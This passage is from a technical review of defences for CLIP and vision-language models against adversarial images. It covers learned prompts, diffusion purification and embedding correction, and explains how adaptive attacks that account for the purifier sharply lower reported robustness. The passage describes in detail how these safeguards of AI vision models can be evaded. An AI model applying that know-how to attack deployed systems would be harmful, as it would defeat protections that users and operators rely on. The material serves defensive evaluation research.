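$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,n,$$

where $n$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues ran DiffPure with a time step of 150. If the full schedule has 1,000 steps and follows the constants that Fu and colleagues use, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 66 brightness levels relative to the picture. The attack changes each value by at most 16 levels, so the noise largely drowns it.

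The noise also obscures real detail, which the diffusion model can only approximate. Fu and colleagues tested DiffPure on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, and found that it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 37.1% to 20.9%. Adding less noise would preserve more of the text, but it would also leave more of the attack in place.

### AdvPT behind each kind of processing

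The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked images, first with the hand-written prompt and then with AdvPT. The dataset rows use ViT-B/16. PGD-40 uses ε = 16/255, and Zhang and colleagues don't state the budget for AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Super-resolution, PGD-40 | DiffPure, PGD-40 | Rescaling, PGD-40 | DiffPure, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 13.8 → 60.4 | 59.4 → 81.9 | 60.1 → 87.5 | 54.1 → 80.3 |
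| Pets | 43.6 → 68.3 | 84.1 → 86.9 | 81.9 → 87.4 | 78.9 → 84.7 |
| Food101 | 58.1 → 69.9 | 68.6 → 70.5 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 61.1 → 65.5 |
| SUN397 | 40.5 → 69.9 | 55.0 → 63.9 | 56.9 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 61.4 |
| DTD | 32.1 → 58.2 | 36.9 → 60.8 | 39.9 → 64.4 | 35.1 → 60.8 |
| EuroSAT | 43.3 → 76.7 | 29.7 → 59.6 | 40.6 → 75.4 | 32.9 → 59.1 |
| UCF101 | 35.4 → 58.4 | 60.4 → 72.2 | 58.6 → 72.1 | 56.7 → 70.8 |
| ImageNet | 18.3 → 34.9 | 56.6 → 61.1 | 53.3 → 61.6 | 55.5 → 60.4 |
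| Average, ViT-B/16 | 35.6 → 62.1 | 56.3 → 69.6 | 58.8 → 74.5 | 53.2 → 67.9 |
| Average, ViT-L/14 | 45.3 → 67.9 | 63.5 → 76.3 | 67.3 → 81.9 | 59.2 → 74.1 |

AdvPT improves on the hand-written prompt in 63 of the 64 comparisons across the two models. The exception is Pets on ViT-L/14 with DiffPure, where accuracy falls from 90.6% to 90.3%. (One of the gains is doubtful. The 69.9% for SUN397 with super-resolution is identical to the figure beside it for Food101, and Zhang and colleagues mark the lower 67.1% as the best result for SUN397. It may be a copying error.)

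Zhang and colleagues describe DiffPure as slow but slightly more effective than the two faster kinds of processing. But in their results, rescaling does better than DiffPure on average, with either prompt and on both models. On ViT-L/14, rescaling with AdvPT gives the best result on all eight datasets. DiffPure does especially badly on EuroSAT's satellite pictures, probably because its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs.

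Once DiffPure is in place, it matters little whether the attack is PGD-40 or AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-40 to AutoAttack lowers the score of undefended CLIP on ViT-B/16 from 13.6% to zero, but the score with DiffPure falls only from 56.3% to 53.2%. This is probably because neither attack took DiffPure into account, and an attack that does could lower the DiffPure scores substantially.

### Whether the whole exceeds the sum

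Zhang and colleagues write that combining the two kinds of defence sometimes gains more than the sum of their separate gains. In their example, Flowers on ViT-B/16 under PGD-40, super-resolution alone gains 7.4 points over no defence, AdvPT alone gains 31.0, and the two together gain 54.0, which is 15.6 more than the sum.

On Food101 the result is very different. Rescaling alone gains 65.0 points and AdvPT alone gains 24.8, but together they gain only 66.4.

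The next table extends this check to every dataset on ViT-B/16. It shows how many points AdvPT adds to the hand-written prompt on unattacked images, on attacked images without processing, and on attacked images after each of the three kinds of processing. The combined gain from AdvPT and processing exceeds the sum of their separate gains wherever AdvPT adds more points to attacked images with processing than without it.

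| Dataset | Unattacked | Attacked, no processing | Super-resolution | DiffPure | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 16.2 | 31.0 | 46.6 | 22.5 | 27.4 |
| Pets | 2.2 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Food101 | −1.7 | 24.8 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| SUN397 | 8.1 | 21.0 | 29.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| DTD | 23.5 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 24.5 |
| EuroSAT | 20.3 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 34.8 |
| UCF101 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
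| ImageNet | 3.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Average | 10.2 | 23.4 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 15.7 |

Across both models, the gain from combining a learned prompt with an image-processing defence exceeds the sum of their separate gains in 11 of 48 cases. Nine of these use super-resolution, two use rescaling, and none uses DiffPure. Super-resolution also leaves the most damage from the attack, so there is more for a prompt trained on attacked images to correct.

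Adding the separate gains in percentage points is a strict test when one defence already works well. On Food101, the sum would take accuracy from 14.0% to an impossible 103.8%. Comparing error rates avoids this problem. On ViT-B/16, AdvPT alone lowers the average error rate by 27%. It lowers the error that remains after DiffPure by 30%, after rescaling by 38% and after super-resolution by 41%. ViT-L/14 shows the same pattern. By this measure the defences strengthen each other, but the effect may have nothing to do with attacks, because AdvPT also lowers the error rate on unattacked images by 31%.

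Under AutoAttack, the gain from combining DiffPure and AdvPT is close to the sum of their separate gains. On ViT-L/14, DiffPure alone gains 59.2 points, AdvPT alone gains 15.3, and together they gain 74.1. As explained earlier, much of AdvPT's score under AutoAttack may come from images that the attack skipped because the model already misclassified them with the hand-written prompt. A better-fitted prompt would also correct many of those images after DiffPure, so the nearly additive gains are weak evidence that the two methods provide separate kinds of robustness.

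### How much of the gain is ordinary adaptation

Because AdvPT's prompt is fitted to each dataset, it beats the hand-written prompt by 16.2 points on unattacked Flowers images. If DiffPure restored every image perfectly, AdvPT's prompt would keep that lead even without any robustness.

The gains after DiffPure follow this pattern. On Pets, SUN397, DTD, UCF101 and ImageNet, they are within 1.5 points of the gains on unattacked images. On average, AdvPT adds 13.3 points after DiffPure and 10.2 on unattacked images, so ordinary adaptation could account for about three quarters of the gain after DiffPure. The same calculation gives about two thirds for rescaling and two fifths for super-resolution. The shares are slightly higher with ViT-L/14 for all three defences. These estimates are rough because a gain on unattacked images may not fully carry over to processed ones.

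EuroSAT is the clearest exception. On ViT-B/16, AdvPT correctly classifies 75.4% of attacked satellite pictures after rescaling, but only 68.1% of unprocessed, unattacked ones. AdvPT trains only on embeddings of attacked pictures, so slightly damaged pictures may resemble its training data more than clean ones do. Adaptation to clean pictures can't explain this result.

A direct test would apply the same processing to the images, then classify them with an ordinary CoOp prompt trained on clean images. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test for AdvPT or for their later method, NAP-Tuning. CoOp has slightly higher clean accuracy than AdvPT, so it might do as well or better after DiffPure. It would probably do worse after super-resolution, which leaves more of the attack in the image than DiffPure does.

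The AdvPT paper could have included a similar test of its linear probe, which beats AdvPT on clean images but has little robustness of its own. The probe's score after DiffPure would show how much robustness a classifier still needs when its input images have been purified.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report accuracy on unattacked pictures after processing, although most pictures a defender receives in practice would be unattacked. Results on Food101 suggest that DiffPure could lower this accuracy considerably. AdvPT reaches 84.4% on clean, unprocessed Food101 pictures but 70.5% on attacked pictures after DiffPure. Some of this 14-point drop must come from the remaining attack and some from DiffPure's own distortion, but the results don't separate the two.

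### NAP-Tuning with DiffPure

NAP-Tuning uses learned prompts and correction networks inside the encoders. Zhang and colleagues cleaned images with DiffPure before passing them to NAP-Tuning, and report that the combination scores 12.9 points higher on average across 11 datasets than NAP-Tuning alone. They argue that cleaning the image and correcting features inside the model address different parts of the problem.

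NAP-Tuning's 12.9-point improvement isn't comparable with the 33 points that DiffPure adds to AdvPT on ViT-B/16 under PGD-40, because NAP-Tuning is far more robust than AdvPT on its own and Zhang and colleagues don't name the attack they used. If it was the PGD-100 attack from their main tests on ViT-B/16, accuracy would have risen from 49.9% to 62.8%, about 11 points below NAP-Tuning's clean accuracy.

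The paper reports the improvement from combining NAP-Tuning with DiffPure only relative to NAP-Tuning alone. Without a result for DiffPure alone, we can't tell whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, or how much NAP-Tuning adds to purified images. NAP-Tuning may add a lot by adapting the model to the task, because its prompts and networks also learned from 16 labelled images per class.

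Zhang and colleagues also suggest that defences that already transform the image often combine poorly with further processing. This would apply to test-time methods such as R-TPT, whose protection comes mostly from averaging over cropped and resized views. A second resizing step would add little to it.

### CoAPT: a filter inside prompt tuning

Unlike AdvPT and NAP-Tuning, collaborative adversarial prompt tuning (CoAPT) includes image processing in training. Wang, Ding and Mahanti (2025) describe the method in *Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces*. It first filters the image to remove fine detail while keeping edges, then restores the lost features using the original model's image and text embeddings as a guide. The idea comes from masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

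The filter is a faster variant of total variation denoising. In its standard form, this method replaces the picture $x$ with the solution of

$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\big(|z_{i+1,j}-z_{i,j}|+|z_{i,j+1}-z_{i,j}|\big).$$

The first term keeps the new image $z$ close to the original. The second term, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to reduce them.

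This keeps edges because removing a faint pattern can lower the sum more than removing an edge would, while changing the picture much less. In a row of ten pixels, an edge where the brightness jumps by 100 levels adds 100 to the sum. A pattern that alternates between 8 levels above and 8 levels below the original brightness adds nine differences of 16, or 144. An attacker's broad, smooth changes would survive such a filter better than fine ones.

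Wang and colleagues report that CoAPT balances clean accuracy, robustness and adaptation better than earlier methods on four benchmarks. Their abstract includes the filter in the method but doesn't specify whether it also runs on test images. If it does, CoAPT truly combines image processing with prompt tuning. If it runs only in training, it works more like data augmentation, and only the prompts protect the finished classifier.

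*Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* introduces a related method, DEFEAT, which reconstructs image features in discrete form while tuning the prompt. Discrete features can take only a limited set of values, so a small shift has no effect unless it moves a feature to another value, in which case the effect can be large. DEFEAT acts on features inside the model, so a defender could in principle also clean the image before the model processes it.

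### CoDefend: purification and a written prefix

In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) build a defence in two stages for models that write captions and answer questions about pictures. So its prompt is quite different from AdvPT's, and consists of ordinary words that a language model places in front of the user's question.

For the first stage, Zhu and colleagues collect pairs of attacked and clean pictures. They then fine-tune InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, to turn each attacked picture into its clean version. The instruction is to remove the adversarial noise and keep the original details. DiffPure, by contrast, uses a diffusion model that was not trained on attacked pictures. Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the difference between DiffPure's output and the clean picture can be larger than the change made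 by the attack.

The second stage trains the prefix on purified pictures. For each picture and question $q$, a search looks for the prefix $p$ that makes the correct answer $y$ most likely:

$$p^*=\arg\min_{p}\;L_{\text{CE}}\big(B(\hat x,\;p\oplus q),\,y\big).$$

Here $B$ is BLIP or BLIP-2, two open vision-language models, $\hat x$ is the purified picture, and $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text. The search replaces words one at a time, guided by gradients. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on the results so that it can write a prefix for a new question.

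The main test used the same kinds of attacks as training. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the names of the attacks in brackets.

| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend, purifier only | CoDefend, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (VLAttack) | 52.2 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 65.2 |
| BLIP (BSA) | 42.3 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| BLIP (Transfer) | 50.0 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
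| BLIP-2 (Bard) | 31.3 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| BLIP-2 (Transfer) | 35.5 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Bard) | 25.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Transfer) | 58.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

The test sets must be tiny, so the prefix's apparent gains of up to 10 points could easily be chance. All the percentages in the first row, for example, are multiples of 1/23, and the other rows fit sets of 18 to 32 questions. If the sets are that size, the prefix corrected one question in each of the first four rows, three in the fifth and none in the last two.

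Results were less favourable in a larger test. Zhu and colleagues trained both stages on the Bard attack alone, then tested them against other attacks, using sets that appear to contain more than 100 questions each. On BLIP, adding the prefix to the purifier lowered accuracy under all three unfamiliar attacks, from 58.8% to 50.4%, from 64.1% to 56.5% and from 89.0% to 82.7%. Under the second attack, the full defence did worse than no defence, which scored 61.8%. On BLIP-2, the prefix added 2 points under an unfamiliar attack, and on MiniGPT-4 it made no difference.

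The purifier is the stronger half of CoDefend. It beat DiffPure in four of these five tests with unfamiliar attacks, and it did less harm to unattacked pictures. BLIP's score for how well captions match their pictures fell by 4.4% with the purifier and 9.7% with DiffPure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model and the prefix generator add a noticeable delay, but they don't measure it.

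### DiffCAP: only as much noise as needed

DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture. DiffCAP, the method of Fu and colleagues, chooses the amount separately for each one:

1. It adds a small amount of noise to the picture.
2. The image encoder embeds the noisy picture, and DiffCAP computes the cosine between this embedding and the previous one.
3. If the cosine is below 0.96, DiffCAP goes back to the first step.
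4. Otherwise, a diffusion model removes the noise.

The stopping rule assumes that a little noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture a long way. Once further noise hardly moves the embedding, the attack has probably lost its effect. To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise in steps to 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the cosine similarity between embeddings at consecutive steps was about the same for both groups. The threshold is the clean group's average cosine similarity at that point.

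They also prove that enough noise restores the original label. Suppose the clean picture with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gets the correct label with probability at least $p_1$, and any other label with probability at most $p_2$. If the attack adds the change $\delta$, the correct label remains the most likely one as long as

$$\sigma\;\ge\;\frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)},$$

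where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The attacks in the experiments cannot meet this condition. If an attack changes every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 2 levels, then even with $p_1$ at 99.9% and $p_2$ at 0.1%, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 250 brightness levels, nearly the whole range from black to white. CLIP couldn't label such a noisy picture with anything like 99.9% reliability. The theorem gives a reason to expect noise to help, but only the experiments show that the much smaller amounts DiffCAP uses are enough.

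Those results are good when the attacks are computed without the purifier. With CLIP ViT-B/32 and hand-written prompts, DiffCAP's accuracy on Caltech101 is 82.6% on clean pictures, 81.7% at ε = 2/255 and 80.9% at 4/255. The attacks were AutoAttack's two PGD-type attacks, run for 100 steps each. DiffCAP also preserves detail better than DiffPure, though it still loses some. On unattacked TextVQA pictures, LLaVA scores 28.3% with DiffCAP, 20.9% with DiffPure and 37.1% with neither.

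DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per picture and DiffPure about 2.3, measured on attacked pictures for a captioning model. Removing the noise takes most of this time. Each round of adding noise and checking the embedding takes about 10 milliseconds, and stopping early cuts the number of denoising steps by about two thirds.

### TTC: attacking the picture back

Test-time counterattack (TTC) needs no diffusion model. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* bases it on the observation that attacked pictures are unusually stable under slight random noise. DiffCAP assumes roughly the opposite. Both may be true, because attacked pictures in the TTC experiments became unstable once the noise was strong enough.

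TTC first adds random noise $n$ of at most 4/255 per pixel value and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, the picture is probably clean, and TTC stops. Otherwise, it runs two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from its original position while keeping each pixel's change within 4/255. The final change is a weighted average of the random start and the two steps, with about 87% of the weight on the last step. The counterattack uses no labels or text. It moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but doesn't guarantee that the new position is correct.

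On 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, and lowered average clean accuracy only from 61.5% to 59.8%, though clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 10 points. At ε = 4/255, with five steps instead of two, TTC reached 20.6%, compared with 0.1% for undefended CLIP. The right number of steps depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't normally know, and too many steps damage the image. The paper mentions the extra computation at test time but doesn't report the time per image in its main results.

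### Tuned prompts with the newer processing methods

The main tests of DiffCAP and TTC on CLIP use hand-written prompts, so they don't show what a tuned prompt would add, though AdvPT's results with the older methods give some indication. DiffCAP brings accuracy on Caltech101 within 2 points of its clean level, which leaves little for a robust prompt to correct, so most of the gain would probably come from adapting the prompt to the dataset. TTC leaves far more errors, so a prompt trained on attacked images could help more.

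TTC might also suit AdvPT because its counterattack pushes an embedding away from its starting point without using labels, much like the attack that generates AdvPT's training embeddings. When TTC counterattacks a clean image by mistake, the result should resemble the images that AdvPT's prompt was trained on. This could reduce TTC's loss of accuracy on clean images, but confirming it would take an experiment.

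Prompts inside the image encoder may combine less well with TTC than text prompts do. The closest evidence comes from the TTC experiments on adversarially fine-tuned encoders. At ε = 1/255, TTC added 2.5 points of robust accuracy to TeCoA and 13.9 to FARE, compared with 36.5 to standard CLIP. The paper's explanation is that the counterattack relies on the encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes, which adversarial fine-tuning reduces. Unlike text prompts, image prompts also reduce how far an attack can move the image embedding, so they may weaken the counterattack in the same way.

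Image prompts also complicate the stopping rules, because DiffCAP's threshold of 0.96 and TTC's threshold of 0.2 both depend on how far noise moves the encoder's embedding. The TTC experiments on fine-tuned encoders kept the original CLIP encoder only to compute $\tau$. A defender using image prompts could similarly run the encoder without them for this measurement, or could set new thresholds. The published thresholds still apply with a text prompt.

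## Whether the combined defence withstands an attacker who knows of the image processing

AdvPT's text prompt combined with random rescaling classifies 74.5% of attacked pictures correctly on ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues almost certainly computed their attacks on the image encoder without the rescaling step, though their paper doesn't say so outright. If so, the result doesn't show how well the combined defence would withstand an attacker who knows about the rescaling.

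### Why processing destroys an attack that ignores it

PGD on the bare encoder searches for pixel changes that raise the loss when the encoder receives them directly. With processing in place, a small change $\delta$ to the picture reaches the encoder as $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes the effect of the processing. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the encoder's input, the loss rises by about $g\cdot J\delta$. An attacker who ignores the processing chooses $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)$, while one who knows about it chooses $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(J^{\top}g)$.

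Suppose two neighbouring pixels have loss gradient $g=(3,-2)$, and the processing replaces both with their average. The first attacker raises one pixel by ε and lowers the other by ε. Without processing, this would raise the loss by 5ε, but averaging cancels the two changes and the loss doesn't rise. The second attacker raises both pixels by ε, and the loss rises by ε. The processing therefore does give protection, since it reduces the largest rise an attacker can cause from 5ε to ε. But a test that used only the first attack would suggest that no attack works.

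JPEG compression shows the same effect in practice. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for a vision-language model that answers questions about photographs and picks products on web pages. With JPEG at quality 20, the model kept 70.6% accuracy at ε = 8/255 against attacks prepared for milder compression. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the tests also included an attack prepared for strong compression. The paper also cites an earlier test in which JPEG at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attack took the compression into account.

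### Why gradients can fail without the model being robust

Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than JPEG, partly for reasons that have little to do with robustness. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) gives three of these reasons. DiffPure runs a deep network hundreds of times per picture, so the gradient passes through thousands of layers and may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Storing the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient takes a lot of memory. The purifier also adds fresh noise on every run, so the gradient from one run only roughly matches the gradient from the next.

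These problems make damaging pictures harder to find, but the pictures still exist. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on diffusion purifiers. In the first, the attack computed its gradients on a simpler network trained to imitate the purifier and did no better than random noise. In the second, the purifier used only nine steps, so the gradient could pass through the whole defence, and the attack succeeded. The second purifier was weaker, but the first result would have been misleading for any purifier because the gradients carried no usable information.

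Randomness can also provide some real protection, because the attacker has to find a single change that works for most runs. Measuring that protection requires a test that accounts for the randomness.

### What a fair test requires

The attack should target the classifier that the defender actually uses, with its prompt and its processing. If $h_r$ is the processing with random numbers $r$, the attack should look for

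$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{r}\big[-\log p_V\big(y\mid h_r(x+\delta)\big)\big],$$

where $p_V$ gives the class probabilities with the learned prompt. In practice, the attack estimates the average over $r$ through expectation over transformation, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as the standard evaluation for random defences.

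Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommend computing the gradient through the whole purifier or, if that takes too much memory, through a version with fewer denoising steps. They also prefer PGD with this averaging to AutoAttack, because DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but only 46.8% under PGD with averaging.

A tester should also check that the attack is as strong as it can be. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step, and found that doubling either number changed robust accuracy by less than half a point. Lin and colleagues extended their attacks to three times as many steps. They also checked that accuracy didn't rise when the attacker had a larger budget, since a rise would indicate misleading gradients.

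### How purification fared on ordinary classifiers

DiffPure's original evaluation attacked the whole pipeline but computed the gradient with a numerical method that can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim replaced that method with a direct calculation through a shortened purifier. With this change, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. Kang and colleagues computed the gradient through the full purifier using little memory, and added a loss that disrupts the purifier's intermediate steps. Their attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%.

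The next table shows how the estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 changed as the attacks improved. All the estimates apparently use the same large classifier.

| Test | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Attack that approximates the purifier's gradient | 81.4 |
| DiffPure's original evaluation | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | 51.1 |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | 45.8 |
| Kang and colleagues | 45.3 |

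The last two results come from different attacks and differ by only half a point, so DiffPure's true robustness in this setting may not be much lower. Other purifiers did worse. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.6% to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's tests, and DISCO, which doesn't, fell from 47.2% to zero.

GDMP's result is relevant to any purifier that tries to preserve detail. GDMP steers the purified picture towards its input so that less of the content changes. With one measure of similarity, this raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8%. Robust accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 74.0% under the older, approximate attack, but from 38.4% to 6.9% under the full attack. Staying close to an attacked picture evidently preserves the attack too, which was not apparent from the weaker test.

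On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Kang and colleagues lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1% with a ResNet-50 and from 43.2% to 32.8% with a vision transformer.

### What the AdvPT and NAP-Tuning tests measured

Zhang and colleagues define both attack goals on the embedding of the unprocessed image. They introduce image processing only afterwards, as a function applied to finished adversarial images. They do not describe an attack that passes through the rescaling, the super-resolution network or DiffPure.

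The results also suggest that the attacks were computed on the encoder alone, without the rescaling. On Flowers with ViT-B/16, AdvPT with rescaling reaches 87.5% accuracy on attacked images, almost the same as the 87.6% that AdvPT alone reaches on clean ones. An attacker who accounted for the rescaling would be unlikely to fail so completely with a budget of 16/255.

Rescaling alone also beats DiffPure in 12 of the 16 comparisons under PGD-40. This makes sense if the attack was fragile, because rescaling then removes enough of it and damages the picture less than DiffPure does. Lin and colleagues found a very different ranking with attacks designed to survive compression, rescaling, noise and blur. On web pages with an attacked product photo at ε = 64/255, a diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 85.0%. JPEG, added noise and reduced colour depth kept it at 40.0% at most, at settings that reduced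 clean accuracy no more than the purifier did.

The DiffPure scores are suspiciously high. With the hand-written prompt, ViT-B/16 keeps 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet after DiffPure. Kang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy with DiffPure to about 30% on the same dataset, using a quarter of the perturbation budget. The classifiers differ, but their clean accuracies are similar.

None of this proves how Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks, but the text and the numbers are consistent with each other. The scores for the combined defence therefore apply to an attacker who knows neither the prompt nor the processing.

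The evidence for NAP-Tuning is thinner, because its paper doesn't specify whether the attack behind its 12.9-point gain took DiffPure into account. Lee and Kim tested a similar combination, putting DiffPure-style purification in front of classifiers trained on attacked images. When they attacked the whole pipeline, purification lowered the stronger classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% with more noise. DiffPure's original evaluation, which used less accurate gradients, had shown an improvement. NAP-Tuning also trains on attacked images, so its 12.9-point gain would be expected if the attack ignored DiffPure. However, Lee and Kim used a different kind of classifier and a larger attack budget, so purification might still help NAP-Tuning under an attack on the whole pipeline.

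### Purifying CLIP's embeddings

Some newer defences for CLIP correct the embedding instead of the picture. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) move the image embedding towards the text embedding of "a photo of a", a phrase with no class name. The simpler version takes ten steps to raise the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. It needs no diffusion model and takes only 14% longer than plain CLIP. For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, they report 72.6% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 76.3% clean accuracy.

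A note at the start of the experiments withdraws much of this claim. According to the note, the attack's gradient left out part of the purification, so the test "does not constitute a genuine adaptive attack" and the results reflect obfuscated gradients. The abstract still presents the scores as a large advance.

The method's own formula also gives a reason to doubt them. Let $u$ be the image embedding, $\bar z$ the embedding of the sentence without a class, and $w_k$ the vector of class $k$, all of length one. Every step adds some multiple of $\bar z$ to the embedding and rescales what was there, so the final embedding has the form $au+b\bar z$. The class scores are then proportional to

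$$a\,(u\cdot w_k)+b\,(\bar z\cdot w_k).$$

If $a$ is positive, the first term ranks the classes as before. The second term favours classes whose sentences resemble the sentence that names no class, whatever the picture shows. Clean accuracy hardly changes, which suggests the second term is usually small. If it is also small for attacked pictures, it can't correct a picture whose embedding lies well inside the wrong class. Most of the 72.6% probably comes from the attack's failure to find such pictures.

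### ATAC under attacks designed for it

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, also correct the embedding, but they did test their defence with adaptive attacks. ATAC flips the picture and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, which gives five altered copies. It then measures how the embedding shifts from the original to each copy. For attacked pictures, the five shifts tend to point the same way. ATAC calculates the average cosine between the individual shifts and their mean. If it exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the original embedding along the mean shift by seven times its length. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the copies. This is probably a misprint.)

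Under ordinary PGD-10 at ε = 4/255, ATAC averages 80.9% accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 60.2% on clean images. A classifier shouldn't do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh argue that the attack uses the correct label to choose which way to push the embedding, so reversing the push reveals the label. Their tests on six datasets support this. ATAC's accuracy is 35.4% under an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class and 37.5% under one that ignores the labels. Letting the ordinary attack change pixel values by half the brightness range raises accuracy to 88.7%.

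They then designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC, one to trigger the correction and mislead it, and one to avoid triggering it. They did the same for TTC, the defence that counterattacks the image. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent over six datasets at ε = 4/255.

| Defence | Ordinary PGD-10 | Attack that triggers the defence | Attack that avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
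| TTC | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |

ATAC loses about nine tenths of its robust accuracy under the stronger attack. On the texture dataset DTD, its accuracy falls from 76.1% to 3.3%. The adaptive attacks ran for only ten steps, so longer ones might lower these figures further. AutoAttack would not have revealed the problem, because it left ATAC with 60.2% robust accuracy at the same ε on a partly different set of six datasets.

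Su and Balogh call the remaining robustness nontrivial. In their results, ATAC under adaptive attack does about as well as TeCoA's fine-tuned encoder, which averages 6.8% on the same six datasets under PGD-10. ATAC also has much higher clean accuracy, 57.3% against TeCoA's 32.5%. But this TeCoA encoder was fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet and is a weak baseline.

The test covers only two defences, each against attacks designed for it alone. It doesn't include R-TPT or any defence with a prompt tuned in advance. The CLIP-MAD attack weakened a range of test-time defences, which suggests that the problem is widespread.

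### The defenders' case

Purification can keep some accuracy under these attacks. DiffPure kept about 45% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of them, while the same kind of classifier without a defence drops to 0%. Lee and Kim improved on DiffPure by purifying each picture several times, with little noise at first and more later. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, their version reached 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best of three adversarially trained classifiers. This lead is uncertain because they used only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. They also measured 38.7% for DiffPure in that test, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 28.1%.

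Attackers without access to the model's gradients do far less damage. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure kept about 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks that only query the classifier, compared with 89% on clean pictures. The 85.0% that Lin and colleagues report is also for an attacker with limited knowledge, who has the model but doesn't know about the purifier. A company that keeps its processing secret may face mostly attackers of this kind.

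Attacking a purifier can also be slow. *Keep It Real* reports a rate of 16 pictures a day on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, even with the nine-step purifier. That may deter someone who needs thousands of pictures, but not someone who needs one. The lighter defences don't slow an attacker this much. Su and Balogh's attack on ATAC, for example, took 0.65 seconds per picture.

### Measuring prompts and processing together

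To measure how much robustness AdvPT adds beyond the image processing, a researcher would have to attack the complete pipeline, including the learned prompt and the random processing. They would also have to test the hand-written prompt and an ordinary CoOp prompt behind the same processing, with a separate attack designed for each, because an attack designed for one classifier makes the others look more robust than they are.

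Results for attackers who know only the prompt or only the image processing would show which is more important to keep secret. Attackers who know only the processing are fairly easy to test, because the same attacked images can be used with every text prompt if the attack only pushes the processed image's embedding away from where it was before the attack.

Random rescaling, the image processing that works best with AdvPT, also takes the least compute to test. Its gradient is easy to compute, so an attack with 40 steps and 20 random draws per step needs 800 passes through the encoder per picture. Testing 1,000 ImageNet pictures against a diffusion purifier would take one A100 about two months at the rate quoted in *Keep It Real*, so that test would need a smaller sample.

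The tests should start at a perturbation budget of 1/255. At that budget, AdvPT alone has only 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attacker knows the prompt, so any robustness beyond that would have to come from the image processing or from its combination with AdvPT. The tests should also report clean accuracy after processing.

The most promising case to test is a prompt such as APT's on an encoder that is already robust. But Lee and Kim's results suggest that adding a purifier could make this defence worse, so the test needs to include the same prompt and encoder without image processing.
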